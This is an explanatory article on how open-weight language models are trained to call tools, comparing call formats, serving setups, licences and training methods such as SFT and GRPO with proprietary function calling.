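# Open-weight language models trained to use tools, and how they compare with proprietary function calling

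## What does it mean for a language model to be trained to call tools?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nothing in that loop can look up today's weather or send an email. Tool calling, which many developers call function calling, lets the model request such actions by writing a short structured message that names a function and gives its arguments. An ordinary program, not the model, then runs the function and returns the result as more text.

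Qwen's *Function Calling*, the developer guide to Alibaba's Qwen models, justifies tool calling by two weaknesses of language models. They have no information about events after their training data ends, and they are imprecise at tasks with fixed rules, such as arithmetic. Their output is also a poor match for other software, which needs fixed, structured input and can do little with conversational prose.

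Many models that can call tools are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To call a model open-weight, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, also require access to the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and enough code to run the model on any input, but not the training data. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is proprietary, but its gpt-oss models are open-weight, as are Qwen3 and Kimi K2 (the latter from the Chinese company Moonshot AI).

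### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in Beijing, the request that Moonshot AI's *Tool Calling*, the guide to Kimi K2, also works through. The developer has written a function, `get_weather`, and describes it in a tool schema. The usual notation is JSON, a plain-text way of writing named values:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report current conditions in one city.",
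  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The `enum` line lists the only values that `unit` may take. The model gets this description but not the function's code, so a vague description makes it harder for the model to use the function correctly. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide to its proprietary service, suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the description.

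Next, a chat template turns everything into one long text. Qwen's *Key Concepts* gives the full template for Qwen3. The template puts the schemas in the system message, the block of instructions at the top, along with a few sentences on how to write a call. The user's question follows. Control tokens, which are vocabulary entries that represent structure instead of words, mark where each message begins and ends. The text finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

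If it works as intended, the model continues from there with a call to `get_weather` with Beijing as the city, wrapped in the markers it learned in training. Code on the server, called a tool-call parser, finds these markers, extracts the name and arguments, and passes them to the developer's application as a structured object. It also sets a flag that marks the output as a request rather than an answer.

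The application looks up `get_weather` in its list of functions and runs it. In Moonshot AI's toy version, the function always returns "Sunny". The application adds the call and its result to the conversation, the template renders the conversation again, and the model runs again. The model may then generate an answer saying that Beijing is sunny, or it may generate another call. Moonshot AI's sample program repeats this loop until the model generates a reply without a tool call.

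### The same call in three formats

Model developers use different markers for tool calls. Here is the Beijing call in three of these formats, with the special tokens described in words.

| | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What marks the call | A pair of tool_call tags | Special tokens around the batch of calls, around each call, and between ID and arguments | A message header that names a recipient, and a special token that ends the call |
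| The text inside | `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Beijing"}}` | `functions.get_weather:0`, then `{"city": "Beijing"}` | `to=functions.get_weather`, then `{"city": "Beijing"}` |
| How the result returns | Between tool_response tags, as a special user message | As a tool message that repeats the ID | As a tool message |

The ID in Kimi K2's version links a result to its call and is the only place where the function's name appears. The number at the end counts calls across the whole conversation from zero, so a second weather request would have the ID `functions.get_weather:1`. Other systems use random strings as IDs, and a history full of those can make Kimi K2's next call go wrong.

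The gpt-oss format, Harmony, differs more deeply. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each message from the model belongs to a channel: "analysis" for its reasoning, "commentary" for function calls and "final" for the answer to the user. Harmony also rewrites the JSON schema as a TypeScript-style type definition, in which our optional argument becomes `unit?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit"`. In a developers' discussion on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights, one user instructed gpt-oss-120b to announce its plans and then asked about the weather in Tokyo. The model wrote its reasoning on the analysis channel. On the commentary channel, it wrote a message telling the user that it would call `get_weather`, and then made the call.

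Many other formats exist, and they vary even within a model family. LightLLM's *Function Calling*, the manual of an open-source serving program, shows Mistral's models writing a marker followed by a JSON list of calls, while Llama 3.2 writes a different marker followed by a single JSON object. NVIDIA's *Tool call parsing* pairs the Qwen3 chat models with a JSON parser, but Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Coder with a parser for XML, a notation built from nested tags. DeepSeek's V3, V3.1 and V3.2 each need their own parser.

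### What can go wrong in one call

Even a weather question involves several separate decisions. The first is whether to call a tool at all, since a question like "What is a monsoon?" doesn't need one. When Qwen3 runs without its optional reasoning step, it makes this choice with the first token of its reply, which is either the opening tool_call tag or the start of an ordinary sentence. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb and kept those that showed a contrast. "Write" led to a tool call and "discuss" to a text answer, and they traced this switch to a signal inside the model. Developers can also override the model's choice in OpenAI's service with a setting that forces or forbids a call.

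The model then has to pick the right tool and name it correctly. Qwen's worked example offers one function for the current temperature and another for the temperature on a given date. The user asks about San Francisco now and tomorrow, so the correct response is one call to each. In OpenAI's model card, the sample prompt defines a function named `get_current_weather`, but the sample reply calls `get_weather`. This is probably an editing error, but an application that received such a call would have no function by that name to run.

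Filling in a function's arguments can be difficult. In the San Francisco example, the user says "tomorrow", but the function needs a date, so the model must work out 2024-10-01 from the current date in the message. It must also add the state and country, which the schema specifies but the user left out. Qwen shows two sample runs, one with "San Francisco, California, United States" and the other with "San Francisco, CA, USA". Both satisfy the schema, but a format check can't determine whether a real weather service would accept both.

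Finally, the model has to read the function's result correctly and judge whether it is enough. Qwen3 received 26.1 and 25.9 degrees, reported both, and correctly added that tomorrow would be slightly cooler. A weaker model might invent a temperature after the function returned an error, or call the same function repeatedly.

These errors compound. Suppose a model gets each of the four decisions right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. It then gets a whole call right about 92% of the time (0.98 to the fourth power), and ten calls in a row right only about 45% of the time. Real models can sometimes notice and repair an error, so the true decline may be gentler, but small differences on single calls can still matter a lot on long tasks.

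### Native and prompted calling

Any model that follows instructions reasonably well can call tools, at least crudely. In prompted calling, the developer describes a format in the prompt ("to use a tool, reply with a line like this") and writes code that searches the output for it. In ReAct, a well-known example, the model writes its thoughts and actions as plain text while a program checks for predefined stop words. Qwen advises against such templates for reasoning models because a stop word may appear in the model's reasoning and trigger unintended behavior.

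Native calling uses the format the model was trained on. OpenAI added tokens to its tokenizer specifically for its Harmony format. Native calling can also rely on instructions in the prompt, as in Qwen3's native template, which explains in English, in every prompt, how to write a call. Training strongly inclines the model to follow the format but doesn't guarantee that it will, and Qwen tells developers to have countermeasures ready for output that breaks the format.

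A freshly pretrained model has learned only to continue text, not to use the chat template. It usually learns to call tools through two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example outputs, such as transcripts in which a correct `get_weather` call follows a question about the weather. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model's own attempts at a task are scored, and training makes the better ones more likely.

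Ordinary text contains few examples of multi-step tool use for a model to imitate. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI got around this by generating demonstrations on a large scale with simulated and real tools, and then applying RL. OpenAI reports that it trained gpt-oss with RL techniques similar to those behind its proprietary o3 model, and taught it to use a web browser, a Python notebook and arbitrary functions that developers define. Developer-defined functions are the most demanding of these because a developer's schema may describe a tool that appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to learn to read schemas in general.

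### Constrained decoding

A server can also make certain format errors impossible by using constrained decoding, which at each generation step blocks any token that would break the required format.

Suppose the model has already written the city and is about to fill in `unit`. It gives "centigrade" a probability of 0.5, "celsius" 0.3, "fahrenheit" 0.1, and everything else 0.1 between them. (These numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.) Left alone, the model will most likely write "centigrade", which the schema does not allow. A constrained decoder sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the rest by their sum:

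p′(celsius) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75  
p′(fahrenheit) = 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25

The output now has to be valid, but it can still be wrong. For example, the user may have wanted Fahrenheit, and a call with Nanjing in place of Beijing would also be valid.

OpenAI offers this kind of enforcement as "strict mode", and describes calls without it as best effort. In strict mode, the schema must list every argument as required and forbid extra ones, so the service would reject the weather schema above if the developer switched strict mode on explicitly. The developer can fix this by making `unit` required but allowing it to be null. OpenAI also lets developers supply a grammar for tools that take free text, but warns that a complicated one can push the model into output that follows the grammar but has the wrong content.

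### What a service bundles and what a download leaves out

A customer of a proprietary service sends schemas and messages and gets back parsed calls, and the provider handles the steps in between. OpenAI's service, for example, inserts the schemas into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on, bills them as input, parses the output and, in strict mode, enforces the schema. The customer still has to run the functions.

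Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a whole system, with hidden steps before and after the language model itself, and argue that outsiders cannot reliably attribute the system's behaviour to the model inside it. This complicates any comparison with open models, because a proprietary system's high score may reflect a better model or better processing in the hidden steps.

Kimi K2 is an unusually good example of the difference, because Moonshot AI both publishes the weights and runs its own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match that service using vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. Moonshot AI's service rewrites all earlier call IDs into the expected format before the model reads them. It also runs a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to prevent the model from calling tools not included in the current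 request. The downloaded weights came with neither, and vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer at the time.

Someone who downloads weights therefore has to provide the hardware and configure the server. SGLang is a serving program whose setup guide, *Kimi K2*, calls for eight GPUs with at least 140 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models are far easier to run. A single command starts Qwen3-8B on vLLM, but it has to name the right parser. The chat template usually comes with the tokenizer files and has to work with the server's own code. OpenAI tells people who use gpt-oss through a host such as vLLM or Ollama that they need not worry about Harmony, since the host handles the formatting. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, is more concerned, because the hosts translate Harmony into a more common format and the translation may distort what the model wrote.

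The agent harness is the program that supplies the model's prompt and tools, executes its calls and manages the growing conversation. The weather loop is a harness of a few dozen lines. A harness for programming work does more: Mavrin's, for example, runs commands in a sealed-off container, retries malformed calls up to ten times, and stops the run when the model exceeds its step limit. Proprietary function calling still needs a harness, though vendors sell those too.

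A harness can use tools from other developers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which servers offer tools to models. A weather company could publish one MCP server, and any harness that supports the standard could fetch its schemas and send it calls. MCP governs only the traffic between harness and tool, so models keep their native formats whichever server is used. Qwen3 still writes its tags, and gpt-oss still writes Harmony.

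## Which open-weight models have been trained to call tools?

In early 2024, open-weight models had barely begun to compete at function calling. That March, the top ten of the *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* included only one non-proprietary model, Gorilla, whose developers also ran the leaderboard (Willison, 2024). As of December 2026, tool calling is standard in leading open-weight models. The models range from Google's FunctionGemma, which has 270 million parameters (trained weights) and can run on a phone, to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about ten thousand times as many.

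### From Toolformer to general models

Schick and colleagues at Meta published Toolformer in February 2023. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert tool calls into ordinary text. In a sentence like "Of 1,250 applicants, 300 (24%) were accepted", for example, the model might insert a calculator call for 300 / 1,250 just before the percentage. The researchers ran each call and kept it only if its result made the next words clearly easier for the model to predict than they were with no call, or with the call but not its result. Then they fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls.

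Toolformer needed only a handful of human-written examples per tool, but it was trained to use just five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search. Developers couldn't add a new function just by giving the model its schema.

In May 2023, Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley released Gorilla, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned to choose among roughly 1,600 machine-learning programs and write the line of code that calls the right one. They also trained a version with documentation in the prompt, so that it could adapt when the documentation changed. A successor, Gorilla OpenFunctions, was the model on the 2024 leaderboard. It writes structured calls in OpenAI's style for functions that the developer describes.

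Other models fine-tuned mainly for tool calls followed in 2024. Salesforce released xLAM, a team led by Huawei researchers released ToolACE-8B, and IBM released granite-20b-functioncalling, which still has an entry in Red Hat's *Tool call parser type reference*. Developers made most such models by fine-tuning an existing general model, often another company's, on a large set of example calls.

Meanwhile, the developers of general models began to include tool calls in training. Mistral AI did so with version 0.3 of its 7B model in May 2024, and Meta with Llama 3.1 that July. According to vLLM's documentation, though, Mistral 7B has trouble making several calls at once, and Hermes 2 Theta, a model from Nous Research, lost some of its tool-calling ability when its developers merged it with another model.

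In July 2025, Moonshot AI made tool use a main selling point of Kimi K2, a very large general model. CGTN's *China's Moonshot AI launches 1T-parameter model, open-sourced at release* (2025) reports that the company emphasized agent tasks and tool integration. OpenAI released gpt-oss a few weeks later. Moving tool use into general models made sense because writing a correct call is only a small part of most long tasks. An agent that repairs a program also has to read code, plan a change and understand the error message if the change fails.

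### How to tell whether a model has had this training

Few developers publish all their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer what a model learned from.

The easiest way to tell whether a model was trained to call tools is to check its downloaded files. A chat template with a place for tool schemas suggests that the developer trained the model to read them, and a special token reserved for tool calls is stronger evidence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an earlier generation of DeepSeek's models, includes the instructions that the model receives, in which every tool-call tag contains a special token spelled "DSML". A model would not pick up such a token from ordinary web pages, so it must have learned to use it in training designed to teach tool calling.

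The files can also mislead, because anyone can write a tool-calling template for a model that wasn't trained to call tools. Some models support tool calling even though their default template does not, and NVIDIA explains how to supply a custom template for them. ToolACE-8B and another specialist, watt-tool-8B, have no tool tokens. Their developers trained them on a format that is described in plain text in the prompt.

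A tool-call parser in a serving program is even weaker evidence. vLLM has parsers for xLAM, FunctionGemma, IBM's Granite, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B and OLMo 3, among others. This shows that someone wanted to run tool calls with these models, but not that the models are good at it.

Many model cards only list function calling as a feature. A technical report that describes the training is better evidence that a model was trained to call tools. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, explains where the training tasks came from, how the team checked them and which agent harnesses the model was trained in. Even a detailed report is hard to verify without the training data, and NVIDIA is unusual among large developers in publishing most of its own.

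Independent tests show what a model can do, whatever its developer discloses. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) tests a way of showing models what their tools return. In its runs without that help, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of 49 agent tasks in one benchmark and 53 of 78 conversations in another. A good score doesn't prove that the developer trained the model to call tools, because prompting alone can also work well. The evidence of training is strongest when test results come with a native tool-calling format and a description of the training, as they do for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and gpt-oss.

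### Large general models

Most large open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. Kimi K3, for instance, has 896 experts and selects 16 per token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, and the number of parameters active for each token roughly determines how much computation that token takes.

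The table below lists some of these models. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. A name in brackets in the format column is an earlier model from the same family, and the newer model may use the same format.

| Model and developer | Weights available | Total / active parameters | Licence | Native call format | Disclosed about tool-use training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Kimi K3 License | Special tokens (Kimi K2) | Emphasis on long tasks; reasoning kept between calls |
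| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Its own licence | Special tokens (Kimi K2) | RL across hundreds of domains at once |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek | September 2026; updated October | 552B / 8B for input, 16B for output | MIT | XML-style DSML tags (DeepSeek-V4) | Imitation tools, generated tasks, RL in several harnesses |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | By July 2026 | 753B / 40–55B | — | XML-style tags (GLM-4.7) | — |
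| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Alibaba | February 2026 | 397B / 17B | Apache 2.0 | XML-style tags | RL in a very large number of agent environments |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi | By October 2026 | — | — | — | Technical report and some RL environments |
| Beam-1.0, Reflection | By October 2026 | 501B / 23B | Apache 2.0 | — | — |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA | By October 2026 | 120B / 12B | — | — | Technical report and most of the data |
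| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | August 2025 | 117B / 5.1B | Apache 2.0 | Harmony | RL with a browser, Python and developers' functions |
| gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI | August 2025 | 21B / 3.6B | Apache 2.0 | Harmony | Same as gpt-oss-120b |

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the weights followed on 27 July. The sizes in the table come from the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At four bits per weight, the precision that Moonshot AI uses, the 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, not counting the memory needed for conversations. In its launch post, Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, so few organisations can run it themselves, even though anyone may download it.

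Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, so it is the same size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes its gains to a much larger RL run spanning hundreds of domains, but doesn't describe the tools in detail. The company promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November. In late November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) still described it as the largest open model in the world.

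*Beyond Task Success* (2026), an independent study of how efficiently agents use tools, includes an example in which Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had to work out which of several candidate shapes matched an image. Kimi K3 studied parts of the image and the candidates separately, and failed after 64 calls. Kimi K3.1 Pro compared each complete candidate with the image and succeeded after 35. This is only one task, but it shows that a model can make dozens of valid calls and still fail.

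DeepSeek's release, V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September, is smaller and much better documented. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4, came out in April 2026 in two sizes, according to *Indexing the Unreadable* (2026): V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. V4.1-Flash has two active parameter counts because nearly all input passes through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, while output passes through all of them. This suits tool use, in which the model often reads long files or search results and then writes a short call.

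The report on V4.1-Flash also gives one of the fullest accounts of tool-use training from any large developer. DeepSeek's staff and partners used the model in their daily work and volunteered records of this use. The team built imitations of the business software that appeared in those records, copying its schemas, output formats and restrictions, and generated tasks from cases in which the model had failed. The RL runs used multiple harnesses, including DeepSeek's own, the open-source OpenCode and several versions of Anthropic's Claude Code.

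In the same announcement, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its service immediately and said that from 14 September it would send requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash. Customers who had tested their tools with V4-Pro would then get a different model under the old name, but anyone who had downloaded the V4-Pro weights could keep using them.

Xinhua reported in July that Alibaba had previewed Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights soon. *Lightweight Tool Probing* tests a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, but neither the preview nor the test establishes that the public can download a Qwen3.8 model. The table therefore lists the older Qwen3.5. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of conversations between a user and a tool-using agent, includes Qwen3.5 among its open-weight models and links to the files.

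GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu. *J-tau* lists it as open-weight too. By September, DeepSeek was comparing its model with the next version, GLM-5.3.

The main source on the Xiaomi, Reflection and NVIDIA models is *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a 20 October survey of new open models. Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the same base as its predecessor but spent far more on RL. It also published some of the environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), which Brand and Lambert say is rare at this scale. They describe Reflection's Beam-1.0 as the strongest American open model with a permissive licence, and say NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super is small enough to run on a powerful laptop.

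The newest large model is *K2-Horizon* (2026), whose technical report appeared in November. Despite its name, it isn't one of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. The largest version has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. In its developers' report, it scores close to GLM-5.2 on several tool-use benchmarks with roughly half as many active parameters. The developers describe the whole series as open source, not just open-weight.

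### Why many formats now look like XML

Like Qwen, DeepSeek moved from JSON to XML-style tags. It switched between V3.1 and V3.2 and kept the tags in V4. NVIDIA's list of parsers also includes tag-based formats for GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax M3.

DeepSeek's explanation involves escaping, the marking of characters that would otherwise have a special meaning. In JSON, quotation marks show where a piece of text begins and ends, so any quotation mark inside the text needs a backslash. Suppose an agent wants to save the line `print("done")` to a file. The argument in JSON is:

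```json
{"content": "print(\"done\")"}
```

When a tool call passes a program as a JSON string, the model may need to add hundreds of backslashes to escape characters such as quotation marks, and omitting one makes the call invalid. In DeepSeek-V4's format, the model writes text unchanged between tags and labels it as text. It still writes numbers, lists and other structured values in JSON. DeepSeek reports that this format reduced both escaping failures and tool-call errors in its experiments.

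Some recent models also keep earlier reasoning in the conversation when they use tools. When tools are in use, DeepSeek-V4 keeps all its reasoning even after the user sends a new message, whereas V3.2 discarded it at that point. With Kimi K3, developers have to send each of the model's messages back complete, including its reasoning and tool calls. Moonshot AI warns that the model's output can become very unstable if a harness leaves the reasoning out.

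### Small general models and specialists

Small models are attractive for tool calling because many applications need only a few functions and a quick response. Several developers train their small general models to call tools, and the specialized tool-calling models from 2024 and 2025 are still available.

| Model and developer | Weights available | Parameters | Licence | Native call format | Disclosed about tool-use training |
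|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | | | | | |
| Gemma 4, Google | April 2026 | Up to 31B | Apache 2.0 | Its own notation, not JSON | Function calling listed as a feature |
| Qwen3.5 small models, Alibaba | 2026 | 4B, 9B, 27B and others | Apache 2.0 | XML-style tags | Same general account as for the large model |
| Ministral 3, Mistral AI | December 2025 | 3B, 8B, 14B | Apache 2.0 | A marker before each call | Function calling listed as a feature |
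| Granite 4.0, IBM | October 2025 | 3B to 32B | Apache 2.0 | JSON between tool_call tags | Function calling listed as a feature |
| **Specialist** | | | | | |
| FunctionGemma, Google | December 2025 | 270M | Gemma terms | Special tokens around each call | Tool definitions and example interactions |
| xLAM-2, Salesforce | April 2025 | 1B to 70B | Non-commercial | JSON list | Simulated conversations, some of them public |
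| Hammer2.1, MadeAgents | Late 2024 | 0.5B to 7B | Non-commercial | JSON list | Examples with disguised function names |
| watt-tool-8B, Watt AI | December 2024 | 8B | Apache 2.0 | Python-style list | SFT and training on preferred answers |
| ToolACE-8B, Huawei-led team | 2024 | 8B | Apache 2.0 | Python-style list | Generated dialogues, some of them public |

The two groups differ in what the developer trained the model for. Of Google's two small models, Gemma 4 is a general assistant that can also call functions, while FunctionGemma does little besides call functions. It is meant to turn a request to set an alarm for seven, for example, into a call to the phone's alarm function. Google recommends fine-tuning it further on the specific functions an application uses. At 16 bits per weight, FunctionGemma takes up about half a gigabyte.

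Specialist models can also be large. The largest xLAM-2 model has 70 billion parameters, more than any Gemma 4 model, and Salesforce trained the series on conversations in which the user gradually reveals what they want. The distinction between specialist and general models is also unclear because developers of general models now do so much RL on agent tasks that tool use is arguably the main purpose of some of them.

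Every specialist model in the table except FunctionGemma dates from April 2025 or earlier, while nearly all the large general models date from 2026. All the open-weight models that *J-tau* tested in October 2026 were general ones, including a Gemma 4 model with about 4 billion effective parameters and a Qwen3.5 model of similar size. Someone choosing a small model today would probably start with one of these, unless the application must run on very limited hardware or has a fixed set of functions that justifies fine-tuning.

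### What the licences allow

Not all open-weight models can be used commercially. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow commercial use, modification and redistribution with few conditions. DeepSeek applies the MIT licence to both the original release of V4.1-Flash and its October update. xLAM-2 and Hammer2.1 have non-commercial licences, which suit research but rule the models out for most companies' products.

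The Kimi K3 License falls in between. Under a clause quoted by Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models as a service must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using Kimi K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Willison credits Moonshot AI with consistently calling the model "open weight" and never "open source". Despite the clause, seven providers were already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, on the day the weights came out, most of them at about Moonshot AI's own price. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a separate licence, named on its download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), so the terms for Kimi K3 may not apply to it.

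A model with a permissive licence can still face other legal restrictions. Brand and Lambert report that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. They could not tell whether the order would also affect models that other developers had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs.

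## How is tool use trained into an open-weight model?

Developers who describe their training mostly follow the same order. They take a pretrained model, have it imitate examples of good tool use (SFT), and then let it attempt tasks while software scores the results (RL). Some start preparing the model before SFT. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on its MiMo models, describes an extra phase between pretraining and SFT that included recordings of agents at work, to give the model more approaches to try once RL began.

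### Writing examples to imitate

People rarely write out tool calls, so developers have language models write them and then discard the bad ones. Salesforce researchers published a simple version of this method, APIGen, in 2024 and used it to train xLAM. A language model reads the schemas of a few functions, then writes a user's request and the calls that should answer it. Each example then has to pass three checks.

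Suppose the request is for the weather in Beijing. A format check discards a call that isn't valid JSON or that leaves out the required city. An execution check runs the call and discards it if the function returns an error, as it might for a misspelt city. A call for Nanjing would pass both checks, so another language model compares the request with the call and its result, and rejects the example if they don't match in meaning. This check is the least certain, because the checking model may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the example.

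*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) describes the public xLAM dataset as 60,000 checked examples covering 4,211 functions. Each example is one request followed by one or more calls, so training only on xLAM gives a model no examples of follow-up questions or requests that need no tool. ToolACE fills some of these gaps with dialogues in which language models played the user, the assistant and the tools. The dialogues cover about 26,500 functions and include several calls at once, as well as requests for which the assistant should not call a tool. Glaive-FC-v2, from the company Glaive AI, mixes function calls with ordinary chat in 113,000 conversations.

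Laskar and colleagues removed near-duplicates from all three datasets, including more than half of Glaive's conversations. They set some examples aside for testing and counted those left for training.

| | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 56,443 | 9,715 | 46,204 |
| Conversations with several turns | 0% | 4.5% | 92.6% |
| Several calls at once | 54.2% | 17.2% | 0% |
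| No call needed | 0% | 56.1% | 73.3% |
| Average calls per example | 1.69 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

These proportions matter because SFT trains the model to copy whatever the examples contain. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in the example's assistant messages. The penalty, or loss, for one token is −log p, where p is that probability. If the example says "celsius" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20. At 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Laskar and colleagues calculated the loss only on the assistant's messages, so the model could use the request and the tool's results as context but didn't learn to write them.

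### Simulating the tools and the user

xLAM's examples end when the model has written its calls. On a real task, the model also has to read the results, recover from errors and talk to the user, so Moonshot AI's 2025 pipeline for Kimi K2 generated whole conversations.

Kimi Team report that they began by collecting more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and generating over 20,000 synthetic ones. For the synthetic tools, they started with broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, and worked down to specific applications. They then created thousands of agents by combining system prompts with sets of tools. For each agent they generated tasks, each with a rubric that specified what counted as success, how the agent was expected to use its tools and what to check along the way.

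A language model then played the user, with a given personality and style of speech, while a simulator played the tools. The simulator kept track of changes, so if an agent cancelled a booking, for example, the booking would be gone when the agent looked again. It also made some calls fail or only partly succeed. Finally, a language model judged each conversation against the rubric, and the team kept only those that passed. This produced tens of thousands of training examples.

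Kimi Team acknowledge that a simulated tool may not behave like the real one. For programming tasks, they used real sandboxes, which are isolated computers where the agent's code ran and automated tests checked it. They say the generated data significantly improved the model's tool use, but give no before-and-after scores with that claim, so it is hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the RL that followed.

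A developer can use one good model to help train the next. To train Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI generated candidate examples with its predecessor, Kimi K2, a reasoning version of Kimi K2 and some unreleased in-house models (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). Other developers can download a model's weights and use it in the same way. In *WEFT* (2026), Kimi K3 wrote the training examples for models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, with up to four attempts at each turn.

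Kimi K2.5 also learned to use tools on images from examples that contained only text. In these examples, the model manipulated images by writing Python code, and training on them was enough to get it started on visual tasks such as counting objects. Adding examples with images made the results much worse in early tests, possibly because good image examples were scarce. The team credits the text-only result to pretraining, during which the model had already learned to connect text with images.

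### Scoring one imperfect call

SFT shows the model good answers but not its own mistakes. In RL, the model writes its own answers, so the developer needs a way to score them. Laskar and colleagues used a reward with three parts:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × name + 0.5 × arguments

The format score is 1 if software can read the output as a list of calls; otherwise, the whole reward is 0. The name score is the share of expected calls for which the model named the right function, and the argument score is the share of expected arguments that have the right value.

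Suppose a user asks for the weather in Beijing in Celsius, and the model calls `get_weather` with the right city but with "fahrenheit" as the unit. The format and the name are right, and so is one of the two arguments:

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Each unneeded call subtracts another 0.1, and made-up arguments reduce the argument score. When no call is appropriate, the model gets 1 for making none and 0 for making any.

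Partial credit lets the model learn from a nearly correct attempt, but 0.75 is generous for a call that gives the user the wrong units. Laskar and colleagues contrast partial credit with the all-or-nothing reward used in Nemotron-Tool-N1, a 2025 project in which a single wrong argument reduced the reward to 0.

### Comparing a group of attempts

A score of 0.75 doesn't reveal whether the model did well or badly for that request. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL method that Xiaomi and Laskar and colleagues used, answers this by having the model attempt the same request several times and comparing each reward with the group's average. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

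advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Here is an invented group of four attempts at the Beijing request.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| Wrong unit | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Wrong unit, plus an unneeded call to another tool | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Output that software can't read | 0.00 | −0.60 |

The average is 0.60. Training makes the tokens in the first three attempts more likely, the correct call most of all, and those in the last one less likely. The call with the wrong unit gets a small boost here only because the group was poor. If the other three attempts had all been correct, the average would have been about 0.94, and the same call would have had an advantage of about −0.19. As the model improves, then, GRPO begins to discourage mistakes that it once encouraged. (The original version of GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's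 rewards.)

If every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Xiaomi therefore leaves out groups in which all attempts pass or all fail, and Moonshot AI selected reasoning problems of moderate difficulty for Kimi K2.

Kimi K2's own RL method uses the same group average in another formula. For each attempt it minimises

(reward − average − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

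where τ is a setting that limits how far the model moves. The expression reaches zero when the attempt's probability has grown by a factor of e^((reward − average)/τ). If τ were 1, the correct call in the table would become about 1.5 times as likely.

### Rewarding a finished task

Comparing a call with a reference answer works when there is one right call. A long task can have many good solutions, so developers usually check the outcome. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulations of more than 150 kinds of service. The reward depended on whether the calls and arguments were valid, whether the database ended up in the right state, and whether the result met the user's request, as judged by a language model.

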